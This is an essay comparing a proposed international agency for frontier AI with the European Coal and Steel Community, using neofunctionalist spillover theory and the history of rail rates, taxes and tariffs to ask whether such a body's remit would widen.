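# Whether general-purpose AI would create spillover pressure as coal and steel did

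## What is spillover, and how could it change an AI body's remit?

Spillover is the idea, from the study of European integration, that when states hand one sector of their economies to a joint institution, they soon come under pressure to hand over others. The political scientist Ernst Haas built a theory on it, neofunctionalism, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states pooled two industries in the early 1950s. Within a few years the same states were integrating their economies as a whole. Since 2023 academics, companies and political leaders have called for an international agency for artificial intelligence, and some of the more detailed proposals limit it to the few most capable models. Whether such an agency could stay within that limit depends partly on whether AI is tied to other sectors in the way Haas thought coal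 and steel were.

Ministers from Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Community's founding treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. It entered into force on 23 July 1952, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). The six states abolished customs duties, import quotas and state subsidies on coal and steel among themselves and put a nine-member High Authority in charge of the resulting common market. Its members served six-year terms, voted by majority and could take no instructions from any government. Their decisions bound states and firms directly, on publication or, for a single firm, on notification. The Community also had a Council of national ministers, an Assembly of national parliamentarians and a Court of Justice. In 1957 the same six states signed treaties creating the European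 Economic Community, a general customs union, and Euratom, a community for nuclear power.

The High Authority's remit covered only coal and steel, but it had broad powers within those industries. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), available from CVCE, an online archive on European integration, allowed it to levy up to 1 percent of the value of output, lend money to firms and fix maximum prices. In a slump that it judged a "manifest crisis", it could impose production quotas if the ministers agreed. It could fine a firm up to 1 percent of annual turnover for knowingly supplying false information. It could also require firms to submit their investment programmes in advance. If a programme relied on forbidden subsidies, an unfavourable opinion from the High Authority barred the firm from financing it with anything but its own money. The power to require investment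 programmes in advance is the closest the treaty comes to some AI proposals, under which companies would disclose large projects before starting them.

The signatories openly wanted more than a coal and steel market. In the preamble, they called the Community "the foundation of a broad and independent community among peoples". Because of that ambition, the European case doesn't prove that narrow bodies grow by themselves, and it may be a poor guide to an AI body whose founders want it to stay small.

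### How one sector leads to the next

*Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter's 2009 survey of the theory and its critics, quotes Haas on the "expansive logic of sector integration". Some sectors depend on each other so closely that a joint institution running one of them meets problems it can solve only by taking in another that is still under national control. Later writers called this functional spillover. The usual example for coal and steel is transport.

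The European single market is a more recent example. In the 1980s the member states set out to complete a market in which people, as well as goods, could cross internal borders without checks. A state that gives up those checks depends on its neighbours' checks at the external borders, so it has reason to want common rules for external borders and short-stay visas. It also has reason to want common asylum rules, because otherwise a person whom one state has refused can apply in the next, and a liberal policy in one country undoes a strict policy in another. Although visas and asylum are far removed from trade policy, governments came to treat common rules on them as conditions for completing the market.

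Niemann and Schmitter add that governments respond to functional pressure only when officials and politicians find it compelling. This is more likely when they care a lot about the original goal and when the dependence on the second sector is strong. For an AI body, the first question is therefore whether there is something it could not do without authority over a second subject. For example, it might be unable to track training runs without some control over chip sales. The second is whether its members would care enough about the original task to grant that authority rather than let the task fail.

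Political spillover works through people's expectations. Firms, unions, parties and officials find that a joint institution now makes decisions that affect them, so they begin to organise, lobby and look for solutions at that level. Haas paid most attention to business associations and trade unions, and thought that even their loyalties might eventually shift. Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, claimed only that expectations would shift, and looked more to the national civil servants who met regularly in joint committees. The coal and steel treaty gave interest groups a formal role from the start through a Consultative Committee, which advised the High Authority. Its thirty to fifty-one seats were divided equally among producers, workers, and a combined group of consumers and dealers.

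In AI, such pressure might come from companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a plan for AI institutions modelled on the nuclear ones, Belfield (2024) expects companies to favour common rules because they will not want to give the same information to a dozen national regulators in slightly different forms. That motive fits Haas's account of spillover. But the companies would be asking for one set of tests in place of twelve, and an AI body could grant that without taking on any new subject.

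Cultivated spillover is expansion that the joint institution's own staff promote. They draft proposals, broker agreements between governments and assemble deals in which each member concedes on one issue and gains on another. Haas saw first the High Authority and later the European Commission, the executive of the Economic Community, in this role. An AI counterpart would be an inspectorate whose director, after a serious accident, offers to investigate accidents in general. It is unclear how much weight to give cultivated spillover. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas who revised the theory, concluded in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002) that the Commission had filled the role only sporadically, and that much depended on who its president was and which large members backed him.

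Haas at first thought the whole process was more or less automatic, but neofunctionalists gave up that claim over the following years. Under the rival view, intergovernmentalism, governments decide how far integration goes by bargaining over their own interests. Intergovernmentalists can accept that coal depends on railways, but they deny that this dependence affects integration until ministers find it worthwhile to act on it.

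### A body to test the idea on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, unlike programs that do a single job, such as reading X-rays. A developer produces a frontier model in a training run, in which a very large number of specialised chips in data centres process text and other data for months. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model.

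Suppose that a group of governments sets up an agency, the reference body, with four powers:

- Companies must register with it any training run above a compute threshold.
- Its inspectors may enter the data centres where such runs take place.
- Its staff test the resulting models, for example for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.
- It can order a company to halt.

The AI body has no authority over how anyone uses AI. A bank that uses a model to help decide on loans, or a hospital that uses one to draft discharge letters, has no dealings with the body.

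The compute threshold does much to keep this remit narrow. Belfield explains that regulators would rather target dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it. They use compute because they can know it beforehand. He takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He also wants the threshold to rise over time so that the rules continue to cover only a handful of systems, which he says means five to ten very large companies.

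The reference body is close to the International AI Agency in Belfield's plan, which he models on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspector of nuclear facilities. His agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance, eventually by auditing data centres, and promote research and access to AI. Belfield mentions halting a training run only as a power of national regulators, so the reference body is stronger than his agency. It is also narrower, because it has no duty to promote anything. Belfield's agency would promote AI partly through help with skills and computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods, so it would deal with how AI is used from the start.

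*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body, an Advanced AI Governance Agency, as one of four idealised models for the international governance of AI. The paper lists "maintaining appropriate scope" among the agency's key challenges, along with winning participation and coping with fast-changing risks. Belfield says the proposal closest to his own is the International AI Organisation, which Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. That organisation would certify jurisdictions, much as international aviation bodies do, and leave companies to national regulators. The reference body deals directly with companies and their buildings, and in that respect it resembles the High Authority more than most international organisations do.

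No such body exists. Belfield thinks building one may take years or decades, and not everybody wants one. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, from the American think tank Brookings, treats AI governance as a landscape of many institutions and recommends expanding it rather than consolidating it.

Direct comparisons between AI institutions and the coal and steel authority are hard to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, lists the precedents scholars draw on when they propose AI institutions. The list includes the nuclear agency, the civil aviation and climate science bodies, the CERN physics laboratory, health partnerships, financial standard-setters and arms control treaties, but not the coal and steel authority. The review also reports objections to the nuclear analogy that bear on any comparison with coal and steel, among them that private actors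 play a large part in AI and that the technology moves faster than institutions respond. Anyone who applies the categories of Haas and Schmitter to AI is drawing their own inferences, with almost no published work to check them against.

### More sites, more authority or more subjects

When people say a body's remit is "widening", they can mean different things. Schmitter distinguishes a body's scope, the range of matters it handles, from its level, how much authority it has over them. One can change without the other.

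In his model they change through crises. A crisis begins when a joint institution disappoints its members because it falls short of its goal, some members think others gain more from it, or its work causes trouble in a neighbouring field. The members then have to reconsider what they have delegated, and they can respond in several ways.

| Outcome | What happens to scope and level | What it might look like for the reference body |
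|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Both increase | Members give it binding powers over a second subject, such as AI in medical devices |
| Spill-around | Neither changes; new problems go to new, separate intergovernmental bodies | States create a forum on military AI and leave the reference body as it was |
| Build-up | Level increases, scope does not | Inspectors who used to need a government's consent may now enter any registered data centre unannounced |
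| Spill-back | Members withdraw from commitments | A member stops registering its companies' training runs |
| Encapsulation | Neither changes | The body registers, inspects and tests year after year, and its members remain as sovereign as before |

Schmitter considers encapsulation the normal fate of international organisations. He finds spill-around easy, because there are always plenty of uncontroversial matters that no organisation has taken up. In his account, build-up appeals to governments when a competent but encapsulated body already exists and changes in a single sector affect its members strongly but unequally. Frontier AI fits this last condition rather well, since a few countries host nearly all the developers but the technology affects the rest too.

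Belfield's own account of the future suggests the same. He expects the first AI institutions to generate "internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes, harmonising standards and preventing free-riding". This is close to neofunctionalism, but every pressure he lists concerns the institutions' original subject. Arne Niemann, who like Schmitter revised Haas's theory, has a separate term for pressure towards closer cooperation inside the same sector, which he calls functional pressure "from within". If that is the main kind of pressure AI produces, the reference body would gain more authority over training runs but none over banks or hospitals.

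An AI body could also grow without any change in its scope or level. Belfield thinks that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some two thousand times his threshold, may be possible by 2030. If governments left the threshold unchanged, many more companies and data centres would come onto the register as training above it became ordinary. The body would need more inspectors and a larger budget, but it would still deal only with training runs and have the same powers over companies. Newspapers would probably call this expansion, but it has little to do with what Haas was trying to explain.

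Schmitter writes that Europe's periods of stagnation were "always followed by a wider and sometimes deeper commitment to common objectives". In other words, the common institutions took on more subjects every time but gained more authority only sometimes. His definition of spillover requires both, so a body that takes on new subjects but can only give advice on them has not spilled over in his sense, however many it adds.

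The Coal and Steel Community itself, however, never took on the new subjects, and its treaty covered only coal and steel until it expired in 2002. General trade and nuclear power went to the two communities agreed in 1957, which shared only the Assembly and the Court with the older body until the three executives merged in 1967. Spillover in Europe thus happened across a family of institutions with the same members and the same kind of law, and a fair test for AI should also count expansion through related institutions. Putting AI in medicine under a sister agency that can also bind companies would therefore be spillover, while handing it to a loose forum that issues recommendations would be spill-around.

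### With China or without it

The reference body could include both the United States and China, or only the United States and friendly states. The second group would be roughly the ten countries and the European Union that Belfield lists in the network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Belfield would start from that network. China has taken part in the wider track of the international AI summits, while more detailed agreements have advanced among American allies.

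The choice of members affects the prospects for spillover as well as how many training runs the body sees. Schmitter lists conditions that he thinks made integration much easier in Western Europe than elsewhere. All the member states were democracies, their citizens could organise freely within and across borders, and another international organisation took care of the region's external security. An allied AI body would meet most of these conditions. With China as a member, the first two would fail, which would greatly weaken political spillover in particular, because it relies on firms and associations that can form alliances abroad and press their own governments. The third would also fail, since no outside organisation looks after security between the United States and China.

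Security is a problem for either membership. Schmitter expects cooperation to start with technical matters and thinks that most organisations "are likely to get encapsulated long before they reach such sensitive issues" as defence. A frontier-AI body would start with those issues, since by Belfield's account fear of cyber-weapons and biological weapons drove governments to regulate these models. Coal and steel were also the raw materials of war, and the six opened their treaty with a sentence about world peace, but they asked the High Authority to deal with prices, subsidies and output, on which members could compromise. An order to halt a rival's most advanced training run leaves less room for compromise.

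Spill-back would also differ between the two cases. Schmitter observes that it typically happens when a single country defects and stops the whole process. If both powers were members, either could do this by leaving, since the other would have little reason to keep accepting inspections alone. If the members were all allies, probably only the United States could stop the process by leaving.

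## What tied coal and steel to the rest of the economy?

Coal, iron ore and scrap began to move between the six countries free of duties and quotas on 10 February 1953, and steel followed on 1 May. Buyers' prices still depended on rail charges, taxes, wages, exchange rates and the price of other fuels, and the governments had kept control of most of these. If Haas was right, some of these ties should have been strong enough to bring new sectors under joint control. One test of each tie is whether joint management of coal and steel would fail if the linked matter stayed under national control.

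Jeffrey Hart explains in *Haas, Ernst B*, a short account of Haas's work, that in Haas's theory a failure leads to spillover only if the members would lose more by going back on the original bargain than they would gain by taking back control.

### Rail freight

Coal is cheap for its weight, so its price rises quickly with distance, and railways did most of the Community's transport. The treaty, in CVCE's text, banned transport rates that discriminated among producers or buyers. Governments kept nearly all other powers over transport. They still set the level of rates, looked after the railways' finances and regulated competition between rail, road and water, according to *L'application du Traité instituant la C.E.C.A. au cours de la période transitoire* (1958), the Assemblée Parlementaire Européenne's study of the Community's first five years.

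A load that crossed a border usually cost more to send by rail than a domestic one. Railways often gave domestic traffic reduced rates that they rarely offered to traffic between member countries. Each railway also restarted its tariff at the border, as if the journey had begun there.

Suppose a railway charges 100 per load, plus 1 per km for the first 200 km and 0.5 per km after that. A domestic trip of 400 km costs 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. If there is a border halfway and the railway on each side charges afresh at the same rates, each bills 100 + 200 = 300, and the customer pays 600. Half of the extra 200 is a second loading charge, and the other half comes from losing the cheaper long-distance rate.

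To remove that surcharge, the railways have to agree on a joint tariff, called a through rate, which prices the whole distance as one trip. A ban on discrimination would not remove it, since both railways in the example treat every customer alike and the load still costs 50% more to ship because it crosses a border.

The High Authority dealt with plain discrimination first. A committee of government experts examined the complaints, and the governments concerned had changed the worst rates by the end of February 1953. The clearest case in *Activities of the Community* (1953), the High Authority's first general report, involves three steelworks that were close together but in different countries, and all exported through Antwerp.

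| Steelworks | Distance to Antwerp | Old rate per ton (Belgian francs) | New rate per ton (Belgian francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athus, Belgium | 254 km | 184 | 222 |
| Rodange, Luxembourg | 257 km | 230 | 268 |
| Mont-St-Martin, France | 260 km | 317 | 293 |

The French works had paid 72 percent more than the Belgian one for almost the same journey. After the reform it paid 32 percent more, and the High Authority attributed the remaining difference to the break at the frontier. Two of the three works ended up with higher bills because the new rates were close to the top of the old range. The Assemblée Parlementaire Européenne reports that this first stage affected 45 million tonnes of traffic a year and produced a net gain of 24 million Belgian francs, or about half a franc per tonne.

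Through rates took two years longer. The six railways charged quite different rates, and Dirk Spierenburg, a Dutch member of the High Authority, told the Assembly in May 1954 that uniform rates were impossible while integration was only partial. The experts proposed starting from an average of the national tariffs. Ministers worried about railway revenues, Germany's position as a divided country and Italy's heavy imports. In November 1954 the Assembly complained about repeated delays.

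The ministers settled the principles on 20 January 1955. They would cut terminal charges, at once for fuel and ore and later for steel and scrap, and apply the same long-distance reductions in every country. The governments concluded the agreement on 21 March, and it took effect in stages between 1 May 1955 and 1 May 1957. The early tariffs covered some of the main routes, such as Ruhr coal to Lorraine and Lorraine ore to Belgium. Italy got an exception that was to end in 1959.

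In the invented example, a complete through rate would bring the 600 back to 400. The real agreement at first made only part of this cut, and the governments promised to look for ways to reduce and then remove the other special charges on international traffic. Still, the Assemblée Parlementaire Européenne found that prices fell. No government had to raise its domestic rates to pay for this, because trade between the six had grown so much.

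How far cross-border rates fell is less certain. *Orchestrating Europe*, a history of European integration, puts the reduction at about 30 percent, which is best read as a rough average. The High Authority's figures for individual routes in 1953, before through rates were introduced, range from a cut of 23 percent to a rise of 21 percent. The same book reports that imports of steel products into France and the Saar rose from 27,700 tons in 1952 to 117,600 in 1953. This increase came two years before the first through rate, so the frontier break made trade more expensive but did not stop it.

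The High Authority proposed the agreement, chaired the talks and pressed governments to act, but it gained no general power over railways. The agreement was an ordinary one between governments and covered only coal and steel traffic. The governments extended it to coal and steel crossing Switzerland in 1956, according to the 1999 decision that ended that extension, and to transit through Austria in 1958. The *Decision of the Representatives of the Governments of the Member States* (2001), published in the Official Journal, ended the main agreement only in October 2001, a few months before the coal and steel treaty expired.

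### Barges and lorries

On inland waterways, governments regulated rates for domestic trips and left international rates to the market, so two barges on the same stretch of river could charge quite different prices. The High Authority thought only the governments, acting together, could fix this. Other international bodies also had a claim to the subject. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine had administered the river long before the Community existed, and *The Rhine Regime in Transition* calls the Coal and Steel Community one of two "rivals" to the Commission. A conference of European transport ministers wanted carriers to agree on rates among themselves. The Assembly's transport committee objected that such agreements would be cartels, which the High Authority was supposed to police.

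In November 1955 an Assembly working group warned that the common market might not survive if river freight and similar questions were left unsolved. The ministers accepted a Rhine agreement on 9 July 1957. The *Agreement concerning freight rates and conditions for the carriage* of coal and steel on the Rhine (1958), which came into force that spring, committed governments to bringing regulated domestic rates into line with the free international ones and to supporting the High Authority "within the limits of its powers". The working group's warning was too strong, since the common market had by then run for five years without a solution.

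Road haulage stayed unsolved for longer, although lorries carried more than a tenth of the Community's coal and coke. Only some governments regulated hauliers' prices, and the High Authority lacked usable statistics on what hauliers charged. In December 1956 the ministers accepted in principle that hauliers should publish their rates in advance, but agreeing on how took much longer. The Dutch fought the High Authority over publication until 1962, when the Court of Justice ruled that coal and steel producers as well as the High Authority must be able to learn the rates (Commercial Motor, *publication of rates the background*).

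### Turnover taxes

Each of the six taxed sales in its own way and at its own rate. A country usually refunded its tax on exports and charged it on imports. German steelmakers objected to this in early 1953, just before the steel market opened. French taxes were higher than German ones, so French mills received a large refund on steel they sold in Germany, which the Germans regarded as an export subsidy.

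Suppose, using invented figures, that steel costs 100 before tax in both countries, and that the tax is 15 percent in France and 4 percent in Germany. If the buyer's country taxes the steel, French and German mills both sell at 104 in Germany and 115 in France, and neither has an advantage. If the seller's country taxes it, German steel costs 104 and French steel 115 in both countries. French mills would then lose customers in both countries because of France's higher tax.

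On 5 March 1953 the High Authority appointed a committee of four economists, chaired by Jan Tinbergen of the Netherlands, to compare the two systems. Some governments cared more about the answer than others. The Fondation Jean Monnet's file on *La Commission d'experts (Tinbergen)* holds twelve items of French memoranda, eight of German and one from Italy. The steel market was due to open two months after the coal market, but the Council of Ministers moved the date to 1 May to give the committee time to finish, as the High Authority explained in *Establishment of the common market for steel* (1953).

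The committee advised keeping the existing practice, reasoning that exchange rates already reflect differences in general taxes. With the invented figures, a fall of about 10 percent in the franc would make French steel at 115 as cheap as German steel at 104. But the franc's rate depends on everything that France buys and sells, and the common market covered only coal and steel. Switching those two industries alone to the seller's tax would have created a distortion, because the franc would hardly have moved and French mills would have borne the whole difference.

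The High Authority then made a narrow rule that a seller entitled to a tax refund could not include the refunded tax in the price. It also asked the governments to review the effects of their turnover taxes on coal and steel by the end of 1953. It acknowledged in its report that it could only send them proposals, since they had "retained jurisdiction in matters of taxation". The six began to harmonise their turnover taxes only in 1967, under the Economic Community's treaty.

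The dispute had therefore delayed the joint market and threatened to spoil its start. But a rule on what steel mills may put on their price lists was enough to start it.

### Steel from outside

The common market also conflicted with the governments' separate tariffs on steel from outside the Community. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg charged much lower duties than the other three members. Once duties within the Community were gone, an importer could bring foreign steel in through Rotterdam and send it on to Germany, so the higher German tariff would no longer protect German steelmakers.

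The six had foreseen this in the convention on the transition period. The three low-tariff countries could keep importing at their own duties up to a quota meant for their home markets. Above the quota, they had to charge at least the lowest rate among the other members. Importers inside the quota had to promise not to re-export the steel. Some of the higher-tariff countries had suspended their duties, and the governments agreed to restore them for the same reason. The three higher-tariff countries also agreed to lower their rates towards the lowest among them. The High Authority called this the first step towards harmonising the duties.

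This tie was probably the strongest, because anyone could see where the steel would go. It resembles the tie between open internal borders and common visa rules. The drafters dealt with it inside the coal and steel rules, and the governments kept their separate tariffs on everything else.

### Exchange rates and wages

Governments in the 1950s rationed foreign currency, and a buyer who could not obtain francs could not buy French coal. The six member governments therefore agreed to issue import licences and currency for coal and steel automatically. The accompanying papers had to state price and quality, so that no one could use a coal invoice to smuggle capital abroad.

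The member states did not share control of exchange rates. If the franc falls by 10 percent against the mark, French steel becomes 10 percent cheaper for a German buyer, though no French mill has become more efficient. That is a bigger difference than the one caused by freight discrimination against Saar and Lorraine coal, which on long hauls into southern Germany had come to nearly 7 percent of the delivered price. Already in April 1953, the High Authority reported that the gap between Belgian coal prices and those of the other members had narrowed, partly because currencies had moved differently. France devalued in 1957 and again in 1958, and the High Authority had no say in either decision.

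Wages also stayed national, set by employers and unions under each country's own rules. The High Authority could intervene only in special cases, such as when a firm undercut its rivals by paying abnormally low wages. Differences in pay did not stop trade in coal or steel. High wages raise a mine's costs, as thin seams do, but a productive mine can afford them. Miners' unions later campaigned for a European statute with common conditions of employment, the sort of pressure Haas expected from organised labour, but the governments never adopted one.

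The Community compensated mines that were at risk of closing because of high costs, and did not intervene in wages. It set aside 1,350 million Belgian francs for Belgian coal mines in the first stage. The Belgian government paid half, and German and Dutch mines paid the rest through a levy. Including aid for Italy's mines, the levy came to 1.1 percent of the German and Dutch mines' average receipts.

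### Customers and other fuels

The price of coal mattered to every household and factory that burned it. German mines had to sell to favoured customers below the normal price. The discount averaged 15 marks per ton for households, fishing fleets and merchant ships, and 5 marks for power stations, gasworks, the federal railways and river barges. Other customers paid more to make up for these discounts.

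The High Authority reviewed the German list of discounts customer by customer. It ended the discounts for power stations and gasworks because it expected little effect on the cost of living. It also ended the discount for merchant ships, which gave German ships an advantage over those of other members. Households and fishermen kept theirs for social reasons. River barges kept a smaller one, on condition that Rhine shipping companies of every nationality received it. Through its authority over the price of coal, the High Authority thus changed costs in power generation and shipping, which it did not regulate.

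The treaty did not cover oil, natural gas or hydroelectric power, although they competed with coal. A government that cut its tax on fuel oil could take customers away from every mine in the Community, and the High Authority could not prevent it. Few people minded in 1953, because buyers needed all the coal the mines could produce and the High Authority was busy setting maximum prices. The problem became serious later in the decade, as cheap oil took coal's markets. By then it could no longer be treated as a detail of the coal market, and the six member states had very different interests in oil. In April 1964 they agreed a protocol with aims for a common energy policy, but it gave no joint institution authority over oil.

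### What made a link strong

The test separates the links fairly well, though it does not predict how far governments will go in dealing with them.

| Link | What happened to the joint market while the matter stayed national | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on outside steel | Foreign steel would have entered through the cheapest border | The six, inside the coal and steel rules |
| Discriminatory rail rates | Buyers paid according to nationality, which the treaty forbade | The High Authority with each government |
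| Turnover taxes | The steel market opened late | The High Authority, for price lists only |
| Rail frontier break | Trade grew, at a surcharge | The governments, by agreement in 1955 |
| Rhine barge rates | Trade grew, with unequal rates | The governments, by agreement in force from 1958 |
| Lorry rates | Trade grew, with unequal and often unpublished rates | Nobody in the 1950s |
| Wages and exchange rates | Competition shifted, but trade continued | Nobody |
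| Other fuels | Little at first, then coal lost its customers | Nobody |

The links at the top of the table were strong because the High Authority could not do what the treaty required until somebody dealt with the linked matter, which made it hard to postpone. The link to the rail frontier break was weaker, and the governments took two years to deal with it. They might have taken longer if the treaty's transitional convention had not already required a study of through rates by experts within two years. The negotiators of 1951 had foreseen several of these problems and written procedures for them, so part of what looks like pressure building up after 1953 was the six governments carrying out an existing plan.

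Strong links also did not need large remedies. The strongest led to tariff quotas for certain steel products and a rule about price lists, far short of joint control of trade or tax policy. Members of the reference body could likewise give it records of chip sales and keep control of the rest of the chip trade. The test for AI should therefore include whether a fix covering only frontier AI would be enough. If so, the link may add one power to the body without bringing a whole new sector under it.

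Some links with large economic effects created only weak spillover pressure. A devaluation could change the terms of competition more than years of work on freight rates. But freight discrimination appeared on invoices, so three neighbouring steelworks could compare their Antwerp freight bills, and everyone could see which government's railway was responsible and what it ought to change. The exchange rate, by contrast, affected every exporter in France at once, and a government could not give steel its own rate without disturbing the rest of its trade.

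## Did those ties produce the wider Community, or did governments choose it?

On 25 March 1957, four years after the joint coal market opened, the six governments signed a treaty for a general common market. The disputes over freight and taxes had not required one. If coal and steel led to the wider Community, they must have done so partly by changing what people wanted, which was the part of the process that interested Haas most.

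### The case for spillover

Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors in several countries "are persuaded to shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre. His best evidence came from people who had changed sides. West Germany's Social Democrats, the main opposition party, voted against the coal and steel treaty in 1952 and for the Economic Community in 1957. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, one of Haas's sternest critics, quotes Haas's "chief finding" that industries "initially opposed to integration" came to support it once they felt that a joint authority could deal more easily with problems they shared.

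Haas wrote that interest groups and politicians support or oppose joint institutions "on the basis of a calculation of advantage". A union that had opposed the High Authority might turn to it simply because the Authority's decisions now affected its members' jobs. Politicians who wanted those members' votes would then have a reason to support joint action, whatever they thought about a united Europe.

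Haas also saw an economic pressure, writing that integrating one sector "begets its own impetus toward extension of the entire economy". After 1953 a French mill could sell sheet steel to a German carmaker free of duty, but the carmaker still had to pay French duty to sell the finished car in France. Steelmakers' customers could then ask why they should not trade freely too.

The events of the next few years seemed to fit. The talks that led to the 1957 treaty began at Messina in June 1955, when the Community's foreign ministers met to choose a new president for the High Authority. The six gave the new Community the same four kinds of institution as the first and completed their customs union ahead of schedule. According to Niemann and Schmitter, Haas saw a "geographical spillover" in Britain, which had stayed out but was now moving closer because it feared isolation. He expected a political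 community to emerge by about 1970, before the treaty's twelve-year transition period ended.

### The case for bargaining between states

Moravcsik agrees with Haas that economic interests drive integration. Haas argues that earlier integration creates those interests, but Moravcsik traces them to changes that would have happened anyway, such as the growth of trade between industrial countries. He concludes that "national preferences rarely result from unintended spillover".

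The order of events before the 1957 treaty favours Moravcsik's view that governments chose the wider Community. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had run a customs union since 1948. The Dutch foreign minister, Johan Willem Beyen, proposed one for all six countries in the winter of 1952–53, before the steel market had opened, so he cannot have got the idea from seeing that market work. The Dutch depended on trade, German manufacturers wanted export markets, and the French government wanted buyers for its farmers' produce. The final treaty offered something to each of them.

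The choice of sectors also fits badly with spillover. Attempts in the early 1950s to pool other single sectors had failed. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind the coal and steel plan, wanted atomic energy to come next. But Moravcsik points out that the Community concentrated on freeing markets, above all through tariff policy, and did much less in atomic energy and public transport, where governments planned and intervened. The 1957 treaty promised a common transport policy, but in 1985 the Court of Justice found that the ministers had still unlawfully failed to open international transport to carriers from other member states.

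The governments gave the new Commission far more subjects to cover than the High Authority had, but less authority over them. The High Authority had taken most decisions on coal and steel itself, whereas the Commission proposed and the ministers usually decided. Schmitter's definition of spillover requires both the range of subjects and the authority over them to increase, so the most famous example of spillover is doubtful.

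The economic historian Alan Milward argued in his main book, *The European Rescue of the Nation-State*, that governments integrated to strengthen their own states. In his account, they used the common market to pay for the growth and welfare that kept their citizens loyal. In Hymans, Kuru and colleagues (2022), *Forum 33 (2022) on the Importance of the Scholarship of Stanley Hoffmann*, the historian Kiran Klaus Patel notes that this view is close to that of Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist. Hoffmann wrote that the Community "helps preserve the nation states far more than it forces them to wither away".

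Haas had relied on package deals between governments. Hoffmann's best-known objection, in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966), was that these work for tariffs and farm prices, but "on a vital issue, losses are not compensated by gains" elsewhere. Cheap steel, for example, does not make up for losing control of one's army. He compared Monnet's method to eating sovereignty leaf by leaf, like an artichoke, and argued that as the leaves disappear, governments can see what is coming and guard the heart more closely. He was writing just after France had boycotted the Community's ministerial meetings in 1965.

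Later research has challenged this position. In the same collection, Patel reports that historians working from the archives now give more weight to cross-border lobbies, the Commission and the Court than Milward did. His own study of the common agricultural policy led him to the same view. Another contributor, Tommaso Pavone, argues that Hoffmann ignored the lawyers and judges who made European law binding inside the member states. Hoffmann qualified his sharp distinction between economic and vital matters in 1982 and later agreed that he had underrated the Commission.

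Most of this evidence concerns the decades after 1957, so it supports Haas's account of how the Community grew more than his account of why it began. The governments had their own reasons for wanting a common market, and at least one had proposed it before they had any experience with coal and steel to learn from. The older Community did provide six governments used to negotiating together, institutions to copy, and some former opponents who now voted yes. These probably made agreement easier, but it is hard to say whether it would have failed without them.

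### Haas changes his mind

Haas at first wrote, in a passage that Moravcsik quotes, that the progression from a common market to an economic union and then to a political union "is automatic", and that in Western Europe its logic "can push no other way". His admirers Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, call it a fallacy to read Haas as claiming that spillover is automatic, while Niemann and Schmitter write that he initially believed it was. Schmitter co-wrote both pieces, but Haas's own words support the second.

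By 1968, in a new preface to his book, Haas had admitted that he had neglected the wider world, and he now allowed for what he called the "dramatic political actor". The obvious example was Charles de Gaulle, the French president. According to Ruggie and colleagues, the simple reason Haas lost faith was that de Gaulle stopped the gradual growth of the Commission's authority and the planned move to majority voting.

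In his 1975 essay *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, Haas attributed neofunctionalists' disappointment to their "not allowing for the possibility that actors' motives change". Groups that once saw integration as the way to get what they wanted could come to want other things. Rosamond (2005), in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, thinks many readers have mistaken this essay for an obituary for neofunctionalism. He argues that a theory about shifting expectations probably always had room for expectations that shift away from integration. This is a fair defence of the theory's logic, but it gives up the forecast that had made the theory exciting.

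Integration sped up again in the mid-1980s, when the member states agreed to complete the single market. In 1991 they agreed on a common currency, which they had rejected several times as too great an intrusion on sovereignty. Ruggie and colleagues quote the verdict that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong". The currency can support either explanation, however. Some of its supporters called it the "mother of all spillovers", but the end of the Cold War and German reunification had also made the other governments anxious to tie Germany down. An intergovernmentalist would say this outside shock explains the timing.

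Shortly before his death, Haas wrote a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), which the University of Notre Dame Press reissued in 2004. He wrote that the neofunctionalist tradition "has a new lease on life" and was "no longer obsolescent". He was praising revised versions of the theory and did not go back to automatic spillover.

Niemann's revision, the most developed of these, treats integration as a contest between pressures for it and countervailing forces. One such force is what he calls sovereignty-consciousness, the resistance of people who object on principle to giving powers away, often because of national traditions. Another is domestic constraint, such as a hostile lobby or coalition partner, or a legal system that makes the common rule hard to adopt. Depending on their strength, these forces can stall or reverse integration.

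Moravcsik objects that a theory with so many possible outcomes can't be proved wrong. If the Community grows, that counts as spillover, and the theory has other terms for when it stops growing or shrinks. Schmitter sees the variety as an improvement, because a theory of integration should also explain disintegration. Moravcsik's objection has force unless someone says in advance which circumstances should lead to which outcome.

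### What the public thought

The common currency allowed a test of one part of the argument. Monnet's followers expected its needs to force the member states into political union, whereas economists such as Nicholas Kaldor and Milton Friedman expected its strains to turn people against the project. In *Monnet's Error?*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) used the Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey, to compare pro-European feeling between countries and over time. They studied the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU before its eastern enlargement.

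Guiso and colleagues found that support for Europe seems to have dropped after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which committed members to a single currency, and again with the euro crisis of 2010. Support for the euro held up even in a very deep recession. In a 2014 summary, they attributed this mainly to fear. They thought much of Europe was afraid to go back and had no interest in going further, though people understood that the existing arrangement was economically unsustainable.

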